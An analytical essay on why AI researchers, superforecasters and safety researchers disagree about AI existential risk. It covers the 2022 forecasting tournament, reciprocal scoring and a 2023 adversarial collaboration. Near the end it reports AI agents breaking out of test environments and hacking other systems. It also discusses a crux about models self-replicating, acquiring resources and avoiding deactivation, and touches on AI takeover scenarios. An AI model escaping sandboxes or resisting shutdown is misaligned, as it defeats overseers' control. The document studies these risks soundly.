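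The mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from ranges about 20 points wide and the median moved up by one range. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Estimates rose more among people who had heard less about the arguments before.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
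|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The larger rise among newcomers is what one would expect if people learn from arguments, since someone who has heard a case many times has little left to learn from it. The groups started with similar estimates, so having less room to rise does not explain why the more knowledgeable people's estimates stayed about the same. But newcomers may also be easier to sway with a bad argument. The fall in experts' estimates comes from only two people and could easily be due to chance.

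Everyone in the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, so the results are weak evidence of how sceptics would react. Half of those present did not complete both surveys, and those who did answered the second one straight after the talk, when they may have felt some pressure to agree with it. The surveys had no comparison group, and nobody asked the audience again weeks later. At the Munk Debate, where two committed sceptics argued the other side, support for the motion fell slightly.

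### What counts as evidence

Researchers can also know an argument and reject it because it is the wrong kind of argument for them. In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt distinguishes two approaches to the risks of future AI, which he calls Engineering and Philosophy. People who take the Engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. Those who take the Philosophy approach consider what very advanced systems would be like in the limit, using thought experiments such as the paperclip maximiser.

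The engineering and philosophical approaches can both lead to the conclusion that AI systems with the wrong objectives are a growing problem. An engineer might cite Facebook's recommender system, and a philosopher the arguments in *Superintelligence*. But the philosopher is more confident that the problem is large and could threaten humanity's existence. In Steinhardt's experience, committed engineers regard the philosophical approach as confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers think most engineering work has little to do with long-term safety.

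Steinhardt began mostly on the engineering side and came to think that machine-learning researchers greatly underrate thought experiments. His main reason was empirical. Systems have repeatedly gained new kinds of behaviour as developers made them larger, which suggests that future ones will fail in ways nobody has yet seen. He also thinks that philosophers underrate experiments and that neither approach is enough alone. His estimate that the typical researcher had "~0% sympathy" for Philosophy looks too low, since more than half of those Gates interviewed a few weeks later called at least one fairly abstract argument valid.

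A pilot study by Gates and Collin Burns supports the broader distinction. They showed 28 machine-learning researchers introductory readings on AI safety, and the researchers preferred the more technical and less philosophical ones, which also tended to be by other machine-learning researchers. The participants may have liked the style of reasoning or trusted authors from their own field. The second explanation would be closer to social transmission.

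Researchers can also know the arguments without worrying much, as Bengio did between reading Russell in 2019 and using ChatGPT. If he had taken Field's survey in 2021, he might have counted as familiar with the argument but not very worried.

Surveys of belief also assume that researchers have a probability in mind. Rob Bensinger of MIRI was puzzled that about half of the researchers in the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, while the field carried on much as before. He thought many of them had no firm case for optimism, only a vague sense that things go well by default. A reader of his essay argued that most machine-learning researchers have no probability of extinction in mind at all. In that reader's view, they distrust abstract arguments without direct evidence, so they don't consider extinction among the possible outcomes, and the number they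 give in a survey means very little.

The large framing effects in surveys fit this suggestion, and so does a detail of the AI Impacts test on the public. Participants who gave their estimates with a slider changed them more often, in both directions, than those who typed a number or pressed a button. AI Impacts thinks this is because people could not remember exactly where they had left the slider. Some apparent persuasion in such tests may therefore be a second guess by someone who never had a settled estimate. This explains less well the views of people who have thought about the subject for years. They have settled estimates, and even a much longer debate between the concerned and the sceptical barely changed them.

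## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, paid participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. People who answer surveys, by contrast, rarely gain anything by thinking hard about their estimates and aren't asked to defend them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasting, recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to take part. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate, and 15 studied long-run risks in general.

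Ezra Karger, the economist who led the project with the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, explained its purpose in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that many people were quoting the estimates in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, but these were one philosopher's personal estimates. Other published estimates defined AI risk as anything from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction, so the organisers spent about six months writing precise definitions.

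In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the population below 5,000. Neither definition covers a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive, so someone who fears that outcome most could give low probabilities for both.

### How the tournament worked

Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the main stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and forecast again. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated and submitted new forecasts. In the fourth, they could revise their forecasts one last time before forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

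The tournament had 59 questions, some about events only a year or two away. The organisers could score those forecasts against what happened, but they could not wait until 2100 to award prizes for the rest. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting other people's forecasts.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had proposed dividing forecasters into two independent teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize falls with the square of the error. If the other team is careful and honest, the best way to predict its median should be to research the question carefully and answer it honestly.

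For example, suppose the prize is $100 minus $1 for each squared percentage point of error. The five members of the other team put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 2% and 20%, so their median is 0.5%. Nadia believes the risk is 8%. If she predicts 8%, she is off by 7.5 points and receives $43.75. If she guesses that the others are less worried than she is and predicts 1%, she receives $99.75, though she still believes the risk is 8%. Someone who predicts 0.0001% would also receive $99.75, even though that is 10,000 times lower than 1%. A rule like this gives people little reason to choose carefully between very small probabilities.

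Participants in the tournament gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. Nadia could therefore report her 8% without losing money. But the reciprocal score rewarded her for knowing what other people thought, and only indirectly for thinking hard about her own estimate.

Reciprocal scoring can also reward laziness. Karger and Monrad give the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree on any of these answers, none of them gains by changing theirs alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too to match her answer.

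The method can reward people for ignoring what they know. A forecaster who has read an important article in a little-known language should leave it out of her prediction if nobody on the other team has seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. A shared bias is harder to remove, because a forecaster who expects the other team to be too optimistic scores better by making a similarly optimistic prediction.

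There is some evidence that the method works on questions with known answers. In a randomised experiment, forecasters who predicted one another's answers were about as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups did better than people who weren't rewarded for accuracy. Nobody has yet been able to test this for forecasts about 2100.

### The forecasts

Rose Hadshar gives both groups' median AI forecasts in a summary written with the institute. The experts in this table are only the AI specialists.

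| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to about 37 for 2050 and about 8 for 2100, as one would expect if the two groups disagreed partly about when AI becomes dangerous.

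The superforecasters gave low estimates but did not dismiss the risk from AI. They thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed eightfold.

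Several of the sceptical arguments were specifically about extinction. Teams pointed out that killing everyone would be very hard to organise, and that AI systems would have little reason to hunt down the millions of people in remote places. These are good reasons to consider extinction much less likely than catastrophe, but they don't count against a permanent loss of control.

A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar concludes that the superforecasters' estimate more than quadruples if AGI arrives by 2070. But the new question, as she quotes it, did not specify that AI caused the extinction. In the main tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause were also 1% for superforecasters and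 6% for experts. The apparent increase could therefore come largely from the change in the question.

### Why so few people changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *International Journal of Forecasting*, 2025) found that after four months of discussion "neither side materially moved the other's views".

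If the participants were weighing evidence impartially, it is surprising that their estimates converged so little. Someone who learns that careful people have seen the same evidence and reached a very different number has some reason to move towards that number. Suppose one person puts the risk at 10% and another at 0.1%. If each gives the other's judgement a quarter of the weight, on a logarithmic scale, their estimates become about 3% and 0.3%. This narrows the gap between them from a hundredfold to tenfold, and nothing close to that happened in the tournament.

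Karger and Rosenberg's paper suggests that participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views, which is easier when a forecast is too distant for anyone to be embarrassed if it is wrong. Strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

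The overestimate is good evidence that believers misunderstood opinion outside their own circle. People whose friends and colleagues mostly share a worry tend to think it more common than it is. The overestimate is weaker evidence about why believers became worried, since someone can reach a view through careful argument and still misjudge how many others hold it.

The difference between near and distant forecasts also has an innocent explanation. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses people, perhaps in the 2040s, would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The most and least concerned participants did largely agree on 45 shorter-run indicators. Sceptics' distant forecasts are hard to check too, since nobody in 2030 will be able to show that a superforecaster's estimate of 0.001% for 2100 was too low.

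Some participants blamed the tournament's design. One recalled that by the time the two groups met, people had been working for months and no longer had to post in the forum. Another waited more than a week for replies and never got to know their teammates, "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". The 59 questions left little time to discuss any one disagreement. But the most active participants also kept their views, which lost motivation doesn't explain.

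Each side also thought the other poorly informed. A superforecaster who was worried about AI said many of his colleagues took recent progress for another round of hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. A more sceptical participant complained that most of those who were concerned understood machine learning only superficially. If both were right, participants on each side lacked the knowledge to judge the other's conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought a smaller group together for a longer debate about AI alone.

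Another possible explanation is that people's general outlook shaped their estimates. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Arguments about the goals of AI systems cannot explain why someone expects more nuclear wars. Perhaps some people see civilisation as more fragile than others do, or perhaps some are more willing to write down very small numbers, whatever the subject. Effective altruism could also produce this pattern, because the movement is concerned with all three dangers.

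### Who took part

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament report, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. This was partly because the organisers looked for experts by contacting organisations that work on existential risk, as well as university departments and company laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied, and independent analysts chose those with the most expertise. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

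Meetup attendance is a rough measure of ties to the movement, because some attendees may have disliked the meetup and some people who work for AI safety organisations may never have been to one. The 42% also covers all 80 experts, and the share among the AI specialists may differ. The figure shows that the experts had closer ties to the movement, but not how much those ties raised their estimates.

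The 29 AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from about 0.1% to near certainty, apart from two much lower answers. If 42% of these experts had attended a meetup, that would be 12 people. In the most extreme case, those 12 gave the highest estimates, and removing them would lower the median from 3% to roughly 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' 0.38%. If meetup-goers were spread evenly through the group, removing them would barely change the median. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so selection may account for a good deal of the gap.

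However, the experts' 3% is lower than the median of 5% given by the machine-learning researchers AI Impacts surveyed, although that survey's question included disempowerment as well as extinction. Most of those researchers had no obvious connection with the safety community. If ties to effective altruism had greatly inflated the tournament's figure, it would probably be higher relative to theirs.

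Dropping out was another form of selection. One commenter on the announcement cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. They suspected that experts who agree to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, whereas superforecasters already enjoy tournaments. Nobody seems to have tested this, though a personality questionnaire would have been an easy way to do it.

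The superforecasters were not neutral either. They earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, where forecasters can often do well by expecting little to change. That habit is useful for forecasting elections and economic growth, but it could be a handicap in judging whether an unprecedented technology will change everything within 80 years.

### Percentages and odds

This project also included the experiment in which college graduates' answers changed nearly a millionfold. In another summary written with the institute, Bridget Williams says the participants came largely from Britain and the United States. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages, but below 1 in 10 million when they answered in odds after seeing the examples of rare events.

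The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which mattered more. Someone who has just read about deaths from lightning may give a number of a similar size. A follow-up could separate the two effects by showing some people examples of rare events and asking for percentages, and showing others everyday examples and asking for odds.

Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed than the public. An employee of the institute argued that most of the experts had already thought their views through and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that an effect a thousand times smaller on them would still be enormous. A millionfold change would shrink to a thousandfold one, which is far larger than the eightfold gap between the two groups' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100.

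The experts may also have anchored on earlier estimates. The background material on AI risk listed seven, and four of them were 5%. One participant, who put extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the most extreme respectable opinion and did not want to go above it. Superforecasters read the same material, so anchoring would explain the gap between the two groups only if superforecasters were better at resisting it.

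Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, because most research on forecasting concerns events with a probability between 20% and 80%. The tournament's medians are therefore better evidence of the disagreement between the two groups than of the size of the risk.

### The first results

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (presumably counting different dates separately) were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the forecasts with the outcomes, and the institute published its main findings that September.

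Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and to a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
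|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave better forecasts of all four results. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 500 on the experts' probabilities and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters', which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the results are closely related, because the same advances in language models probably produced most of them. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, it favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

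The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. For 2024, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on the AI questions above, where that made their forecasts more accurate.

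Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

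### What a track record can show

The accuracy check weakens an argument that people who doubt AI existential risk often make: superforecasters, who have a proven record, put the chance of extinction from AI well below 1%. In this tournament, superforecasters were no more accurate than specialists, and they did worse on the AI questions. They were most wrong about how fast AI capabilities would grow, which is the first step in the argument for AI risk.

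People worried about AI risk make a similar argument, that the experts predicted AI progress better and so deserve more trust about extinction. But the experts also gave the actual results only about a one in four chance on average, and skill at predicting benchmark scores may not carry over to predicting what a very capable system would try to do.

The institute also compared individuals, and found no correlation between their accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. This is evidence against a strong relationship in either direction, but 38 questions measure a person's skill imprecisely, which weakens any observed correlation. If luck accounted for 70% of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.16. With around 170 participants, that would only just be distinguishable from chance.

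Reciprocal scores, which measured how well participants predicted other people's forecasts, offered another possible track record. Participants with better scores gave lower estimates of risk. The best-scoring fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. And since more than half of the participants were superforecasters with mostly low estimates, a person with a low estimate could score well just by assuming that others thought the same.

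Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even modest improvements in forecasts, reaching only one to five years ahead, would be worthwhile. The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The result will be evidence of who understood the pace of AI, but it won't settle who was right about extinction.

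Even humanity's survival until 2100 would be very little evidence about which group's forecast was better, because both groups thought survival very likely. The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by then at 0.38%, and the experts put it at 3%. Someone who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 and then saw humanity reach 2100 should raise their confidence in the superforecasters' figure only from 50% to 50.7%.

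## Eight weeks of debate between the concerned and the sceptical

Some readers of the 2022 tournament's results suspected that participants had kept their views because they had barely discussed AI. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project on AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

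As Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the organisers recruited eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons for their forecasts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. The organisers began with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then searched more widely. Because they picked people who disagreed, the gap between the groups does not show how far experts in general disagree.

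The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, on why this century may be the most important in history. Most also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

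### Small changes of mind

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

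Even this small movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. Another moved some probability to AI takeovers that fell outside the definition. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

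People seldom switch sides after an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 study of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents, whereas the participants in the AI project mostly exchanged arguments that many of them had heard before.

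As in the tournament, the definition of catastrophe may have excluded some of the outcomes people feared. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover. In most of his scenarios, AI systems take control of the future while the economy grows and some people survive. The organisers replied that they had also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and that the median was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics. The gap therefore doesn't depend on whether a few people survive, but we can't tell from these answers what the two groups thought of a takeover in which few people die.

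### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was poor engagement, which they tested by asking everyone at the end to list the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for concern is mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly reported the other side's worries about fast progress, the difficulty of alignment and competition between developers.

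But a commenter on the summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out its first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. People can also repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right.

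It is harder to tell whether the sceptics' resistance is evidence against the arguments. One commenter, a superforecaster, argued that if a long argument doesn't change the minds of careful people who have no stake in it, its supporters should trust it less. A participant replied that the organisers had selected these people because they disagreed, so their disagreement was not very surprising. One of the two expert sceptics thought it was still some evidence, because sceptics who found flaws in their earlier thinking could have raised their estimates by a few points. All three arguments are reasonable. The experiment would have been more informative with superforecasters who had not yet made up their minds.

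### How to score a crux

Another explanation is that the groups expected different things from AI in the next few years. If so, events before 2030 should bring their views closer together. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that people forecast in about ten minutes each, and four that they spent about an hour on.

A good crux has to be able to move someone a long way, and has to have a fair chance of doing so. In one of Rosenberg and colleagues' examples, a concerned person puts the risk at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that some event happens by 2030. If it does, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two later estimates average out at the present one:

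0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

They have to. If they averaged 20%, she would already expect to be less worried in 2030, and should lower her estimate now.

To score the crux, Rosenberg and colleagues compared it with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. Their scores match a standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p:

uncertainty = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

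This measure of uncertainty is zero for someone who is certain and highest at 50%. At her forecast of 25%, it is 0.562. Learning how the crux turned out will move her forecast to either 6.2%, where her uncertainty is 0.232, or 29.7%, where it is 0.608. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, her expected uncertainty is 0.533. The crux therefore removes 0.029, or about 5% of what the oracle would remove. That was typical of the best crux for a concerned participant. For sceptics the typical figure was nearly 10%, but they had much less uncertainty to begin with.

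Several popular topics scored zero for the median person in each group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release, and whether AI would divide Democrats from Republicans.

### Why the best shared crux would close so little of the gap

A crux can be informative to one person without narrowing the disagreement between two. The best crux for narrowing disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Some version of this question was expected to narrow disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

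Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if evaluators make the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

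The gap shrinks if evaluators don't make the finding, but grows if they do, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly changes. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's probabilities for the finding into a single estimate of about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before the pair learn the result. The reduction is 5.35% on the researchers' logarithmic measure.

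Yael herself should expect no narrowing, because with her own 31.5% in place of the 22%, the expected gap is 22.7 points again. All the expected narrowing comes from Blake's lower probability for the finding. If he is right about it, Yael will probably have to move down towards him, rather than both moving towards each other.

Low estimates also limit how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%. The median sceptic would have moved from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators made the finding, but gave that only a 1% chance of happening. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and the concerned group disagreed about what the finding would mean. Some would have been reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

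These scores rest on people's predictions of their own reactions, and those predictions may be poor. Concerned participants often expected new policies to barely change their estimates, yet policy was the main reason they gave for lowering them during the project. They also estimated twice what the risk would be if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. Their median estimate fell from 37% after ten minutes' thought to 17% after about an hour, perhaps because some now expected such disasters to provoke a serious response.

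By early December 2026 the main crux had apparently not been met in full. AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems, which makes the abilities in question less hypothetical than they were in 2023. But escaping from a badly built sandbox is different from surviving a determined attempt at deactivation, and no evaluator appears to have announced that leading models have all three abilities. Much may depend on what evaluators count, since renting ordinary cloud servers for copies of itself is easier for a model than hiding in somebody else's secure data centre. None of the 22 participants seems to have published a revised estimate, though the report uses aliases, so a change of mind could easily have passed unnoticed.

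Another of the project's questions, whether AI would be responsible for solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems by 2030, seems to have been answered. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026 probably qualifies. The sceptics had thought such a solution more likely, with a median forecast of 20% against the concerned group's 10%. Neither group expected it to change their estimate of the risk much. But they were considering a solution at any time before 2030, and one as early as 2026 may be stronger evidence about the pace of AI.

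### Whose change of mind would count

For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was about the future opinions of people like themselves. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say they had halved their estimates.

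The scores were small. Learning whether the superforecasters had changed their minds was worth 1.15% of an oracle to the median sceptic and 0.43% to the median concerned participant. Learning whether the alignment researchers had changed theirs was worth 2.43% to the concerned and nothing to the median sceptic, and would probably widen the gap between the groups. One concerned participant, who put the risk at 30%, would have dropped to 15% if the researchers became less worried and risen to about 34% if they didn't. The sceptic paired with her in the report would have stayed at 0.0000001% either way. Since both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, the expected gap grew by about a tenth.

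This could mean that people would simply defer to their peers, or that they trust those peers to respond to evidence. If five careful researchers became much less worried, they would presumably have seen evidence, such as a method of alignment that works. Similarly, someone who sees a row of umbrellas from her window takes her own because she infers that it is raining, not because she is copying anyone.

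Rosenberg and colleagues think the second reading is more likely, and two details support them. If the alignment researchers had halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would have fallen from 25% to 6%. Simply copying the researchers would have brought it to something closer to 12%, although the question also covered falls of more than half. And a sceptic who would not have followed the researchers explained, "It would in reality depend on why they are changing their mind".

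Even on this reading, beliefs depend on social ties, because people decide whose change of mind is a sign of evidence, and both groups mostly chose those who already agreed with them. If something important happened that only alignment researchers were equipped to notice, the median sceptic would learn nothing from their alarm or relief. To separate the two readings, an experimenter could tell some participants only that their peers had changed their minds, and show others the evidence that persuaded those peers. If people moved as far without the evidence as with it, and did not move further when they saw it, that would look more like deference.

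As of late 2026, the alignment researchers seem unlikely to halve their estimates. Recent warnings from Christiano and Soares suggest that both remain very worried. Unless one of them changes his mind, all three of the others would have to become much less worried by 2030.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed about some of the long-term future. Both expected "powerful AI" by 2100, with the sceptics giving it a 90% chance and the concerned 88%. They defined it as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. So most of these sceptics doubted later steps in the argument for existential risk, rather than the arrival of such AI.

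They differed greatly over what would follow. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace people as the main force determining the future was 2045. The sceptics' was 2450, and three of them answered "never". The sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also thought people might decide against using powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive, and gave this a 20% chance, compared with 4% among the concerned. Displacement would not necessarily be a disaster, because the question also covered a future in which people willingly let trustworthy AI systems decide.

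At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, a halving of the population, and average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When a bad outcome from AI first occurs | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

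The medians for the three periods do not add up to the last row, because a different person can give the middle answer in each row. The main point of 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) was that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years.

Part of this agreement comes from the wider definition and part from the longer period. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes, it was less than five times as high by 2100 and only a third higher within a thousand years. Measured as a ratio, most of the convergence comes from counting milder disasters. In percentage points, the wider definition increases the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer period then reduces it to 10. The two groups still disagreed about extinction, with the concerned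 group putting the chance that AI would intentionally cause it by 2100 at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%.

Long-term expectations therefore explain much of the disagreement, but they do not explain why people drew different conclusions from the same possible future. The organisers asked how the risk of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in one year before 2070. Ten participants thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, while others thought it would show that people could control AI well enough to profit from it. Among the concerned, six thought it would mean less risk and five thought it would mean more.

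### Different views of how the world works

Rosenberg and colleagues' last explanation is that the groups disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that people respond to threats. The concerned started from an earlier case of a more intelligent species arriving, when humans spread across the continents and large mammals died out on most of them.

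Each group demanded that the other explain an unlikely series of events. If five things all have to go wrong before humanity dies out, and each has a 30% chance, the risk is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.2%. If five things all have to go right for humanity to survive, and each has a 90% chance, the chance of survival is 59% and the risk is 41%. One concerned participant called the first way of thinking "default-success" and the second "default-failure". The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and events before 2030 can't easily show which is the right place to start.

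The concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, much as people on the philosophical side of Steinhardt's distinction do. The sceptics wanted demonstrations. One of them thought reality usually overwhelms theory unless the theory rests on something like mathematics. Commenters on the Institute's summary questioned whether this was a general difference in outlook. One pointed out that the concerned might trust long arguments only about AI, in which case they could be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another suggested that the concerned need long arguments because the burden of proof falls on whoever predicts something unprecedented. The reply was that this burden does not make long arguments about the future any more reliable. To test whether the difference is general, researchers would have to run the same exercise on a subject where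 neither group had prior commitments.

Different values do not seem to be the main source of the disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, a 2025 working paper on discussions of AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorted the speakers' premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals, and traced the disagreement about existential risk to claims about causes. The sceptics in the Institute's project did not consider extinction less important than the concerned group did, and one of them said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

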